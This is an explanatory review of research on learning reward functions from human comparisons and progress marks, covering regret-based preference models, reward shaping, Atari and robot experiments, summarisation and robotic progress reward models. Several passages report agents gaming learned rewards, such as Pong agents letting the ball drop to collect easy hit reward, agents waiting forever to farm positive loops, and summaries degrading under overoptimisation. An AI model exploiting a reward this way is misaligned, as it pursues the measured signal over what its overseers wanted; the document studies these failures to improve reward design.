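The optimal advantage is also a shaped reward of the kind the shaping theorem covers, since it equals the true reward plus γV*(s′) − V*(s). People who judge clips by regret therefore supply the shaping that Ng's group recommended, and nobody has to calculate V* or write a potential function. This makes the 2017 suggestion precise, because the model gives reward for a step towards the goal when viewers have already taken into account where that step led.

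Real reward models only approximate the advantages, so Knox and colleagues also tested learned advantages. They trained agents on 100 randomly generated grids with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agents learned faster from the learned advantages than from the true reward. But the researchers fitted each reward model to 100,000 error-free synthetic answers generated from the regret model. The experiment shows that learned advantages can speed up training, but not that a few hundred human answers would be enough to learn them.

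If a network has learned the advantages, reinforcement learning is in principle unnecessary, since the agent could pick the action with the highest output. In the conference version of the paper, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) report that choosing actions this way did better than all the Q-learning agents on the same grids.

However, the theory does not explain the result that prompted the 2017 remark. The 1,400 synthetic answers in that experiment followed partial return exactly, so they did not depend on what came after a clip. If the learned reward really was better shaped, the shaping must have had another cause. One possible cause is that the learned reward spreads credit evenly within a clip, which a limited number of comparisons may never fully correct. It would then reward preparatory behaviour too, but only because that behaviour tends to appear in the same clips as success.

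The regret model may better explain results with human labels. But people's sense of progress is only an estimate of V*, and in some Atari games it misled the agents.

### The agent that never arrives

Even answers that perfectly follow regret do not determine the level of the reward. In the corridor, they show that a forward step is worth 2 more than a backward step, but not that a forward step is worth 0.

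Suppose the learned values happen to be 1.1 too high. A forward step then earns 1.1, waiting earns 0.1 and a backward step earns −0.9. The actions are still ranked correctly, so an agent that always picked the highest-scoring action would walk straight to the goal. But reinforcement learning maximises the sum of rewards. From three cells away, walking to the goal earns 3.3 and ends the episode. Waiting for 34 steps earns 3.4, and the agent can keep waiting. It does better still by walking to the cell before the goal and staying there for ever.

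Knox and colleagues describe the general problem in terms of loops, which are sequences of steps that return to their starting state. Waiting is the shortest loop. If any loop has a positive total reward, an agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating it, so it will avoid ending the episode. This is ruinous when the agent should reach a goal. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the episode because continuing can only lower its total reward, which is a problem in tasks where it should keep going, such as a game where survival earns points.

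They checked this in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grids, comparing agents that maximised the sum of the learned advantages with agents that picked the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better, and in the other two, both were close to optimal. The grids were at most five cells high and two cells wide, so the share of failures is weak evidence about larger tasks.

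The remedy tested was to let clips continue after the episode ends. The agent stays in a final state where each further step earns exactly 0, which gives the reward model a fixed reference point. In the corridor, one clip might show the agent taking its last step to the goal and then staying there, while another shows two forward steps farther back. Neither contains a mistake, so a person who judges by regret has no reason to prefer either. A model that assigns 1.1 to a forward step gives the clips sums of 1.1 and 2.2, and so predicts a 75% chance that the person will prefer the second. Training on the person's answers pulls the value of a forward step down towards 0.

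In tests on 30 grids, agents trained without these longer clips performed poorly. Including the clips helped a great deal and brought the best action's value in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. The researchers warn that some arbitrary bias towards or against ending the episode often remains.

Fixed-length episodes also prevent the problem, because a constant error then adds the same total to every trajectory. The 2017 robot experiments used them, though for a different reason. Knox and colleagues suspect that fixed lengths became common partly because the usual method performs poorly without them. But fixed lengths only help when the error is the same at every step. If the model overrates only waiting, so that waiting earns 0.1 and a forward step earns 0, the agent will stand still in an episode of any length.

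### Viewers with mistaken beliefs

The regret model also assumes that the viewer understands the environment. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that this is often untrue, and that one reason people want AI systems is to make decisions they cannot make well themselves.

In their example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure on the right. The viewer wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left would reappear on the right, and therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. If a learning algorithm uses the real layout and models the viewer as knowing it, the only explanation it can fit to this preference is that the viewer wants the robot at the left edge.

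Marklund and Van Roy propose that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward within the clip plus their estimate of the reward that will follow. Their algorithm learns two functions from these judgments, one for the reward and one for people's estimates. Under certain assumptions about people's preferences, they prove that the algorithm learns the correct reward function even when the estimates are wrong.

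One simulation modeled two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One of them believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls. The algorithm recovered the same reward from both people's answers, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons for reasonable accuracy. It learned faster when both clips in a comparison ended in the same state, because the estimates of what would follow then cancelled out. The simulated people were set up to choose by bootstrapped return, so the experiment doesn't test whether real people do.

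Marklund and Van Roy cite the 2017 robot results as a sign that people take future rewards into account. This is weak support, because the suggestion that the learned reward was better shaped was about the run in which a program answered the comparisons instead of people.

Their proposal also reveals a conflict between making a learned reward accurate and making it easy to learn from. In chess, they argue, the reward should reflect only that the person wants to win. Capturing the queen matters to the person because it usually helps, so it belongs in the estimates. Such a reward describes the goal accurately, but it is sparse, so the agent must again learn from a distant result. A reward that includes credit for the capture is easier to learn from, but it contains the person's beliefs about how to win. If those beliefs are wrong, or the environment later changes, the agent is still rewarded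 for acting on them. In the corridor, if somebody moved the goal to the other end, an agent trained on the optimal advantage would still get more reward for walking towards where the goal used to be.

*SP3O* (2026) raises the related objection that the regret model needs evaluators who know or can estimate the advantages. It proposes a model between partial return and regret that still takes future rewards into account but may require people to know less about how the environment works.

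### Asking people to compare differently

All these proposals are attempts to find the formula that best describes people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), again using the delivery task, instead changed how people compare clips so that their choices would better fit a given formula.

In one experiment, 124 people compared clips, and some saw either each clip's partial return or its regret. Nobody told them to use the number, but their answers moved significantly towards whichever one they saw. This would not work in practice, because computing the numbers requires the true reward. In a second experiment, groups of ten people were therefore trained to work out one of the two quantities themselves, and their answers again moved towards the one they were trained on. Rewards learned from the group trained on regret led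 to near-optimal behaviour more often than rewards learned from an untrained group. Training people on partial return brought no such benefit, even when the algorithm assumed that people judged by partial return.

Changing only the wording of the question had a smaller effect, which was significant for some models and settings but not others. The amount of shaping in a learned reward may therefore depend partly on the instructions. For example, the contractors in 2017 were told to prefer clips in which the four-legged robot stood upright, which hinted at what counts as progress.

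People who had learned to judge by regret in the delivery task then compared clips of a spaceship in a different grid, and their answers followed the regret model no better than those of untrained people. Training on partial return did transfer to the new task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue kept the regret training from transferring, because regret is harder to calculate and the people trained on it reported more trouble concentrating. Other researchers avoid the problem by having people mark progress directly, so nobody has to infer it from comparisons.

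## Cases in which a learned reward beat a hand-written one

A learned reward can improve on a hand-written one in three ways, and each needs a different test:

- It may be easier to learn from, although both rewards describe the same goal. An agent trained on the learned reward will then score higher even on the written reward.
- It may capture something people wanted that the written reward missed. The written reward cannot show this, so people have to judge the behaviour themselves.
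- It may cover a task for which nobody had written a reward. There is then nothing to beat, unless somebody writes a reward for comparison.

Irpan's remark about a better-shaped reward is about how easily an agent learns. Most of the 2017 experiments it was based on tested just that, because they used tasks that already had a reward and hid it from the agent.

### Eight simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight standard robot tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a four-legged robot run. They aimed only to come close to the results of training on the true reward. With 700 synthetic labels, their agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, though training was less stable. They did slightly better than those agents only with 1,400 synthetic labels. Human labels were usually a little less effective than synthetic ones, and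 on the task where they did worst, they were about half as efficient.

The set-up favoured learned rewards in one respect. The standard versions of these tasks penalise the robot for applying large forces at its joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person watching a video cannot see those forces. The reward in the comparison therefore mainly covered what a viewer can judge, such as position and speed.

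Human labels clearly beat synthetic ones on one task, a four-legged robot called Ant. The contractors were told to prefer whichever robot was standing upright or, failing that, the one whose centre was higher. Speed was the tie-breaker if both robots were upright or neither was. The hand-written reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less, probably because the bonus was added to the reward for speed. Speed could therefore make up for bad posture, whereas the contractors' instructions always put posture first.

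The learned reward made the Ant task easier to learn, since the agent did better on the task's own reward. But the advantage came from a rule about posture that somebody had written in English. An engineer with the same idea could have tried giving posture priority in the hand-written formula.

### Seven Atari games

The Atari results were more mixed. With 3,300 synthetic labels, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on *BeamRider* and *Pong*. On *Seaquest* and *Qbert*, they approached its performance but learned more slowly. They never matched it on *Space Invaders* or *Breakout*, although they improved a good deal and often passed the first level of *Space Invaders*.

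On most games, agents trained on human labels did as well as those trained on synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often performed about as well as agents given 40% fewer synthetic labels. With human labels, the *Qbert* agent never beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

The exception was the driving game *Enduro*, in which players score by overtaking other cars. An agent that steers at random rarely overtakes anyone, so A3C, the baseline algorithm, had trouble learning from the score. Synthetic labels had the same weakness because they reflected only the score. People tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, so the agent trained on their preferences had something to learn from earlier, and it outperformed A3C. This is the best example in the paper of people making a reward easier to learn from without being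 told to.

However, the resulting agent was only about as good as agents trained on the ordinary game score with DQN, an older algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues later found that a DQN-based agent could also learn *Enduro* from synthetic labels, scoring 1,600 where the 2017 method had scored 0 with synthetic labels. People's sense of progress had made up for the 2017 algorithm's poor exploration, and the DQN-based agent did not need that help.

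### How much of Irpan's summary survives

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) identifies two of its fifteen tasks, Ant and *Enduro*, as cases where human feedback succeeded by shaping the reward. Each result comes from a single training run with human labels, which the paper compares with averages of five runs for Ant and three for *Enduro*.

One good run on Ant could be partly luck. In his essay, Irpan describes training an agent ten times to balance a pendulum, changing only the random seed. Three of the runs failed. He also cites research suggesting that even five seeds may be too few to establish a difference between two methods.

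The summary is therefore right that a reward learned from people can be easier to learn from than the original, and *Enduro* shows a plausible way this can happen. But the evidence does not establish this as a general finding about learned rewards, because the broader result on the robot tasks came from synthetic labels and was only a slight improvement.

### When people credit the wrong kind of progress

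Ibarz and colleagues compared human and synthetic labels again on nine Atari games, this time with agents that had first learned from demonstrations. Human labels worked better only in *Beamrider*, probably because people unintentionally shaped the reward. They were clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and there was little difference in the other games.

In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. That is a sensible way to judge a beginner, who cannot score without hitting the ball, but it let the agent collect reward for hits without going on to score. Sometimes the agent could earn more reward by letting the ball drop, because the restart offered an easy hit. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the contractors penalized the agent for dying, which the game's score does not do, and the agent became passive.

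Ibarz and colleagues had expected people to be most useful in games that require a lot of exploration. In their labels, people did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere. But the agents fell into what the paper calls "reward pits", repeating the same fruitless behaviour instead of exploring further.

The contractors in both *Enduro* and *Pong* rewarded a step that usually comes before success. This probably worked in *Enduro* because a car that keeps gaining on another will soon overtake it. In *Pong*, an agent can keep hitting the ball without ever winning a point. Whether human shaping helps may therefore depend on whether the agent can keep collecting the reward for the intermediate step without succeeding.

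Ibarz and colleagues also compared their learned reward with the true game score. Both sets of agents used the same algorithm and demonstrations, and the learned reward came from synthetic labels:

| Game | Score with learned reward | Score with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 19 | 11 |
| *Private Eye* | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| *Beamrider* | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| *Breakout* | 85 | 310 |
| *Enduro* | 1,200 | 1,930 |
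| *Hero* | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| *Q\*bert* | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| *Seaquest* | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward did better than the true reward in two games and worse in seven. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because the labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience, while the true reward covered every step. An agent that received the true reward on only 1% of its steps would do very badly. Still, if a usable score already exists, training on it would normally work better.

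Comparisons of the agent's behaviour probably contributed little even to the win in *Private Eye*. In these runs, a program also generated labels that ranked the demonstrations above the agent's early attempts. Without those labels, learning from comparisons seriously harmed performance in that game.

### Behaviours without a reward

Christiano and colleagues also taught agents three behaviours that the standard rewards do not specify. The one-legged robot learned its backflip from 900 comparisons, and a two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800. Each took less than an hour of the researchers' time. In *Enduro*, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. It did this for a substantial part of each episode, but changes in the background disrupted it.

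These behaviours had no written reward, but that does not mean nobody could write one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that accompanied the paper, describes an attempt to do so for the backflip. It took two hours and produced this formula:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward speed)

Joint power here is the force applied at each joint multiplied by the joint's speed, summed over the three joints. The robot learned to flip, but the researchers found the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from comparisons.

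The backflip is therefore better evidence that a learned reward can capture something a hand-written one misses, because people can easily recognise an elegant flip but find it hard to write a formula for elegance. But the evidence is thin, because the same team wrote the hand-written reward, labelled the clips and judged the two flips. The learned reward also saved only about an hour of a person's time.

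### A metric that missed what people wanted

Text summarisation is a larger test, with outside judges. Researchers commonly score summaries with ROUGE, a formula that measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Irpan describes a system, built at Salesforce in 2017, that used reinforcement learning to maximise this score. It achieved the highest ROUGE score of the models it was compared with, but its summary of a motor racing story ended in fragments such as "In 11 races. . The race."

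*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) notes that ROUGE works reasonably well for comparing whole systems, but a reward has to distinguish between individual summaries. The paper compared ROUGE scores with human judgements of 2,500 summaries and found that ROUGE could hardly identify the ones people liked. A reward learned from human ratings matched those judgements significantly better, and people rated summaries from systems trained on it above those from the best existing systems.

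In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested how well ROUGE and learned reward models hold up under optimisation. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained the reward models on them. For the test, a language model wrote up to 2,048 summaries of the same post, and a program selected the one that scored highest on ROUGE or on a reward model. The researchers then measured how much people liked the selected summaries.

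Choosing from more summaries improved quality at first and eventually made it worse, whether the summaries were scored by the learned reward or by ROUGE. But with ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level. The test used selection rather than reinforcement learning, but Stiennon and colleagues found that the two methods gave summaries of similar quality when they reached the same average reward.

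ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with human labellers on about 57% of pairs written by a model trained only to imitate human summaries. On pairs from a model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level. The learned reward model still agreed with the labellers 62% of the time, roughly as often as the labellers agreed with each other.

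The learned reward model did better than ROUGE because it measured something closer to what people wanted. Shaping cannot explain the result, because the model scored only finished summaries and so gave no credit for partial progress. ROUGE was a weak baseline, though, since its designers did not intend it as a reward. Collecting the reward model's training data also took thousands of hours of labelling.

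### Learned rewards against experts' rewards

A reward that experts have designed for a particular task is harder to beat. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) compared learned rewards with the default rewards of four simulated tasks. They trained each reward model twice, once with the standard cross-entropy loss and once with a new loss, Soft-TAC. Soft-TAC levels off when a label strongly contradicts the model, so training largely ignores labels the model cannot fit.

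| Task | Learned, standard loss | Learned, Soft-TAC | Default reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander (landings on the pad) | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Hopper (return) | 991 | 1,011 | 2,540 |
| Reacher (return, best near 0) | −30.6 | −23.3 | −3.5 |
| Gran Turismo 7 (lap time in seconds) | 277.7 | 270.7 | 276.0 |

On the first three tasks, people provided the labels, and the default reward worked much better than the reward models, even with thousands of comparisons from each annotator. Hopper and Reacher were also among the eight robot tasks of 2017, where 700 labels had been nearly enough to match the true reward. One possible reason for the difference is that Muslimani and colleagues trained the reward models on a fixed set of labels instead of collecting new ones as the agent learned.

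In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land between two flags, and the default reward is a weighted sum of eight features. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose the eight weights. Five worked without special help, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad only 20% of the time on average. The Soft-TAC reward, learned from 148 comparisons by one person, did significantly better.

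The other six practitioners saw a score showing how well their weights agreed with the same person's preferences. Their rewards led to success 63% of the time, about as often as the learned reward did. People normally discover that a reward is bad by training an agent on it, but none of the practitioners could do this between revisions. So the learned reward beat a designer's unaided attempt but not the polished default. It also relied on the eight features that somebody had already written.

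The racing game Gran Turismo 7 is the one task in the table where a learned reward beat the hand-written one. With Soft-TAC, the agent lapped about five seconds faster than with the default reward. But a program, rather than a person, picked the quicker lap in each of 1,429 pairs, and training adjusted only the weight on progress along the track. Soft-TAC raised that weight from 1 to 7, a change an engineer could have tried by hand. The standard loss lowered it to 0.5 and produced slower laps than the default.

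The same game gives a stronger reason to learn what a default reward leaves out. Its default reward was not meant to produce either aggressive or timid driving. From 118 comparisons, Muslimani and colleagues learned a reward for each style. With Soft-TAC, the aggressive agents collided and left the track more often, while the timid ones kept their distance and finished further back.

A learned reward can also supplement a hand-written one. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a weighted reward learned from human feedback to the task's own reward. This keeps whatever the written reward gets right, but somebody still has to choose the weight.

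### Rewards written by language models

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) combines reward code written by a language model with human preferences. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes six reward functions. The system trains an agent on each, and a person watches videos of the agents and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 uses these choices to write six more reward functions, and the process runs for five rounds. If each choice is counted as a series of comparisons, the total is 49.

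Yu and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated tasks, with a program making the choices. These are the scores on four of the harder ones, with PEBBLE for comparison:

| Task | PEBBLE, 15,000 comparisons | GPT-4, no feedback | GPT-4, 49 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 8.5 | 9.4 | 12.0 |
| Humanoid | 6.2 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Shadow robot hand | 0.2 | 9.5 | 13.2 |
| Allegro robot hand | 0.3 | 23.9 | 25.0 |

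GPT-4 beat the learned reward on all four tasks even without feedback. Most of its advantage therefore came from prior knowledge of such tasks, whereas a reward model has to learn everything from the comparisons.

The comparison counts don't show how much more training GPT-4's rewards required. Each GPT-4 experiment trained 30 agents and reported the best, while PEBBLE trains a single agent. A person would also have to wait several hours between rounds, and not every simulator comes with code that a language model can read. But models newer than GPT-4 would probably write better rewards.

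Yu and colleagues also tried to make a humanoid jump like a real person, a task that had no written reward. Many of the early agents lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which would pass a simple test of whether the robot had left the ground. In the first round, a volunteer chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but never got into the air. Later rewards built on that choice, and the robot learned to bend both legs and lower its upper body before taking off. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred this jump to the best one GPT-4 had achieved without feedback. The first volunteer had recognised partial progress that a simple measure of height would not have detected, but the final reward was still written as code.

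*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tests its method against a stronger hand-written reward, the one used to train GT Sophy, a racing agent that has beaten top human players. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers refined that reward over a long period. In the paper's system, one language model writes candidate rewards and a second compares videos of the resulting drivers. The system also uses earlier comparisons to discard unpromising rewards before training on them. After each round, a person comments on the best driver in ordinary language.

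The resulting agents performed about as well as GT Sophy, although the experiments covered only one car on one track. The comparisons served only to choose between rewards that a person could read and edit, not to train a reward model.

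## Reward models that score progress directly

Episodes are harder to compare when each has a different task than when, for example, two cars are driving the same track. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind faced this problem in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their agents move around a simulated house and spend five minutes doing whatever a person asks. If one person asks for a row of yellow fruit and another, in a differently furnished house, asks whether there is a purple rocket in the room, it is hard to say which agent did better.

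One solution is to run the same request twice from the same starting point. This is easy with text, since a language model can summarise the same post repeatedly. With a physical robot, someone has to reset the scene before the second run. Two long interactions that begin identically may also soon have little in common.

The DeepMind team instead asked people to compare different moments of the same episode. Because the setting and the request stay the same, people only have to judge whether things are going better or worse than before.

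### Marks of progress and regress

The team began with recordings of pairs of people, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. They trained a first agent on these recordings by behavioural cloning. People then gave this agent instructions, and in some sessions a second person watched and took over when the agent failed.

Raters watched the recordings from the agent's viewpoint and clicked on moments of progress or regress. If the instruction was to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf each deserved a positive mark, while picking up something else or wandering into another room deserved a negative one. Raters also judged what the agent said, so a correct answer or a relevant question counted as progress. They made 5.1 million marks over about 365,000 episodes, or about 14 per episode. Most episodes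 had only one rater.

To turn the marks into a reward, the team trained a network to estimate a utility U, a single number for how well the episode has gone so far. Training takes two moments from one episode, t₁ and a later t₂, and looks at the marks between them. If all of them are positive, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁))

where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with two moments in place of two clips. If all the marks are negative, the two utilities swap places. If there are no marks, the loss penalises any difference between the utilities, and training skips pairs with both kinds of mark between them. The team also made artificial mistakes by pairing a recording with the wrong instruction or the wrong spoken answer.

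The reward for each step is the change in utility:

r = U(next) − U(now)

Over an episode, these changes add up to the utility at the end minus the utility at the start. Suppose U is 0 at first, 2 when the agent holds the duck, 0.5 after it drops the duck and 2 when it picks the duck up again. The rewards are 2, −1.5 and 1.5, which add up to 2, the same total the agent would have earned without dropping the duck. An agent therefore can't profit from repeatedly dropping and retrieving the duck, provided U falls by as much as it rose. Nothing similar limited the *Pong* agents that collected reward for hitting the ball. The team discounted later rewards in training, so the cancellation was only approximate.

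The formula resembles the potential-based bonus in the shaping theorem, but that theorem concerns a bonus added to a task's own reward. Here the formula was the only reward, so any error in U changed the goal.

The team also tried a simpler network that predicted the raters' marks and gave the agent a reward of 1, −1 or 0 accordingly. Agents trained this way did better than the cloned agent but significantly worse than those trained with the utility model, possibly because raters choose somewhat arbitrarily when to click. The simpler network has to predict the click, whereas the utility model only has to predict the direction of change between two moments.

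### Scripted rewards and requests from people

Training with live people would have been too slow, so the team replayed recorded instructions in a copy of the original house and let the agent act freely. The recorded person could not respond to the agent, for instance if it asked which ball was meant. Training also continued to reward the agent for imitating the human recordings, so both demonstrations and judgements shaped the policy.

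In live tests, people gave the agents an average of 3.5 instructions per five-minute episode and reported whether the agent succeeded at each one. The trained agent succeeded 89% of the time, which was 93% of the rate people achieved in the same role. It succeeded significantly more often than the cloned agent and finished faster. In a separate test on difficult recorded scenarios, it beat a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters.

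The team also wrote programs to detect success on six simple skills, such as lifting an object, counting objects or placing one object next to another. They used these programs only to test the agents described so far. On the placing task, training on human judgements roughly doubled the cloned agent's success rate. Other agents, trained directly on rewards from these programs, did well on the scripted tests but poorly when people judged them on 162 scenarios drawn from sessions in which people had tried to challenge the agent.

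This is one of the clearest cases in which learned rewards beat hand-written ones on what people wanted. The scripts may have been right about lifting and counting, but they covered only six skills and used instructions generated by a program, while people asked for all sorts of things in their own words. The team could have written more scripts, but found that each took considerable effort and that their success checks were brittle. The learned reward's advantage was its breadth, which required millions of marks.

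As in the 2017 experiments, labelling has to continue as the agent changes. The team tested this with repeated rounds of marking, using requests to build a tower. They trained on marks from 55,000 episodes, collected 66,000 more with the improved agent, and trained again. Each round produced a better agent, and the second agent outscored people on this task.

### Judgements that look only a moment ahead

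Abramson and colleagues warn that this method could make agents short-sighted. Raters find it easier to judge what just happened than its eventual consequences, and every mark counts equally. An agent may then avoid an action that raters have often marked as a regression, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. For example, if a box blocks the shelf, the agent may have to put the duck down before clearing a space.

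People can misjudge progress even when they report it directly. Abramson and colleagues note that judging longer stretches of behaviour would help, but it would also give the agent less feedback.

### Using elapsed time as a label

Few robotics groups can collect five million marks. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that need less human labeling. One option is for people to mark a few key frames and let a program fill in the values between them. The most common fully automatic method assumes that a successful recording shows steady progress, so a frame 40% of the way through gets a label of 0.4.

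These labels take almost no effort to produce, but progress is rarely steady. A robot may spend several seconds aligning a plug and then finish the task almost instantly. Failed attempts have no sensible label, since a robot that drops a cup halfway through has not made 100% progress by the end of the recording. A robot fails often while it is learning, so its reward model has to score failures too.

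Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, tested how far time order alone can go. From recordings of robots and people, they trained three versions of a vision-language model:

- The progress version gave a frame a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.
- The comparison version decided which of two frames was closer to the goal, and paid the robot 1 or −1.
- The completion version paid 1 if the task looked finished and 0 otherwise.

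All the labels came automatically from the order of the frames. All three versions, when used as rewards on new simulated tasks, improved a policy first trained by imitation. The progress version helped most, though a reward that used the simulator's internal state did better. The comparison version may have done worse because it gives the same reward for a tiny movement as for a major step.

The progress scores were useful but rough, differing from the time labels by 0.30 on average. If the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven possible scores, always answering 0.5 would have given a smaller error, about 0.27, but a robot could learn nothing from a constant score. Zhang and colleagues caution that a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress accurately, and that an accurate measure may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot.

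### Bringing in failed attempts

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, added comparisons between attempts so that a reward model could also learn from failures. A failed attempt has no reliable progress label, but it is worse than a successful attempt at the same task. Robometer is a vision-language model trained on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people.

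Training adds up three losses:

- The progress loss uses time labels. Frame t of an expert recording with T frames has the target t/T. The model spreads its prediction over ten bins between 0 and 1, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the prediction and the target.
- The preference loss is −ln of the probability that the model gives to the better of two recordings.
- The success loss trains the model to recognise the final frame of a successful recording as a completed task.

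A program generated the comparisons, so nobody compared recordings specifically for this purpose. It paired successes with failures, and recordings of the requested task with recordings of a different one. It also made artificial failures by rewinding videos. For example, frames 1 to 6 of an expert recording might become 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, so the robot appears to undo its work. The model learns to prefer the original and to lower its progress score as the video runs backwards.

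These comparisons affect the reward less directly than in the 2017 method, where every answer adjusts the step rewards. Robometer has separate outputs for preference and progress, and only the progress output supplies the dense reward. The comparisons can change that reward only through the parts of the network that the two outputs share.

Liang and colleagues measured how well their reward model's final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in new settings, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons without any real failures raised this to 0.54, and adding the failures raised it to 0.64. On two simulated tasks, robots also learned faster with the versions that ranked attempts better.

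The headline result is that Robometer achieved 2.4 to 4.5 times the success rate of the best alternative, depending on how it was used:

- With trial-and-error learning on a real robot, Robometer raised a pretrained policy's success from 20% to 85% on one task and from 20% to 70% on a two-stage task. RoboReward, a rival model that scores attempts from 1 to 5, reached 55% and 20%. Liang and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.5 times.
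- With learning from a fixed set of good and bad recordings, success was 2.4 times as high as with the better of RoboReward and a sparse reward.
- When Robometer selected recordings for a policy to imitate, success was 4.5 times as high as with the best other selection method.

Only the first two results test Robometer as a reward, and each covers two tasks with 20 trials per policy. The 2.5 figure averages two quite different ratios, 1.5 and 3.5. Averaging the success rates first gives 78% against 38%, a ratio of about 2. RoboReward's main weakness was often giving full marks for the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object. Robometer's comparisons between different tasks trained it to avoid that mistake.

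Robometer still observes only video, so it may miss a weak grip until the object slips. It also samples a small number of frames, which can leave out important events in a long task.

### Comparing one quality at a time

Even two attempts at the same task can be hard to compare. For example, one robot might plate a slice of toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets people compare attempts separately on qualities such as speed, hygiene and care. Unlike Robometer, the method uses new human comparisons.

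People watched two complete attempts side by side and chose the better one for each quality. The reward model takes the name of a quality as part of its input, so one network can score all the qualities. Training applies the Bradley–Terry formula to one quality at a time.

The policy then learns to imitate all the recorded attempts, good and bad, with each attempt's score included in the instructions. At test time, the instructions specify high scores. The robot makes new attempts, people compare those too, and the process repeats.

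The table shows success rates on four real tasks. The sparse-reward method imitated the original demonstrations plus any later attempts that succeeded. The overall-preference method used about as many comparisons as Freeform Preference Learning on three tasks and somewhat fewer on the shorts task, but each comparison recorded only which attempt was better overall.

| Task | Imitation only | Sparse reward | Overall preference | Separate qualities |
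|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 68% | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Plate toast | 15% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 10% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 33% | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 31% | 37% | 34% | 75% |

Separate comparisons beat the next best method by 38 percentage points. Asking people only which attempt they preferred overall did no better on average than the sparse reward.

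The cube task favours the new method because the requested bowl varied, and an overall preference cannot express which bowl somebody wants. Without that task, its average lead over the sparse reward falls to about 33 points, which is still large. Each method had 20 attempts per task, so the results for individual tasks are fairly uncertain.

The results were different in a simulated task where a robot had to put two objects into the right boxes in the right order without dropping them. The original recordings contained few complete successes. The sparse-reward method succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 79% for the method using overall preferences and 84% for the one using separate qualities. Most of the improvement came from using comparisons of either kind, probably because they could distinguish better failures from worse ones.

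How the policy used the scores mattered at least as much. Torne and colleagues also tried averaging the scores for the separate qualities and giving attempts with a high average more weight in imitation. The reward model was of the same kind, but success on the simulated task was only 18%. Much of the method's advantage therefore seems to come from keeping the scores separate when training the policy.

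Separate scores also let the robot combine qualities it had never seen together. In another simulated task, the recordings showed fast placements on a left peg but only slow ones on a right peg. When asked for a fast placement on the right peg, the policy using separate scores took about 253 steps, compared with 392 for the policy trained on overall preferences.

Each answer also took a little over half as long to collect as an overall preference, because people gave several answers each time they watched a pair of videos. For the toast task, people chose the qualities themselves and used 41 different labels across 295 pairs. For the other three real tasks, the researchers chose the list of qualities in advance, which was already a form of specification.

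### Are the comparisons what helps?

Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Event2Reward*. Their reward model, released in October, starts from the same time labels as Robometer but adds comparisons within a single attempt. After a robot drops a cup, nobody can say exactly how far along the task is, but it is clearly less far along than just before the drop. The training loss penalises the model unless its score drops by at least a set margin after such a setback, normally 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Other labels mark periods when the robot makes no progress and moments when it recovers from a mistake.

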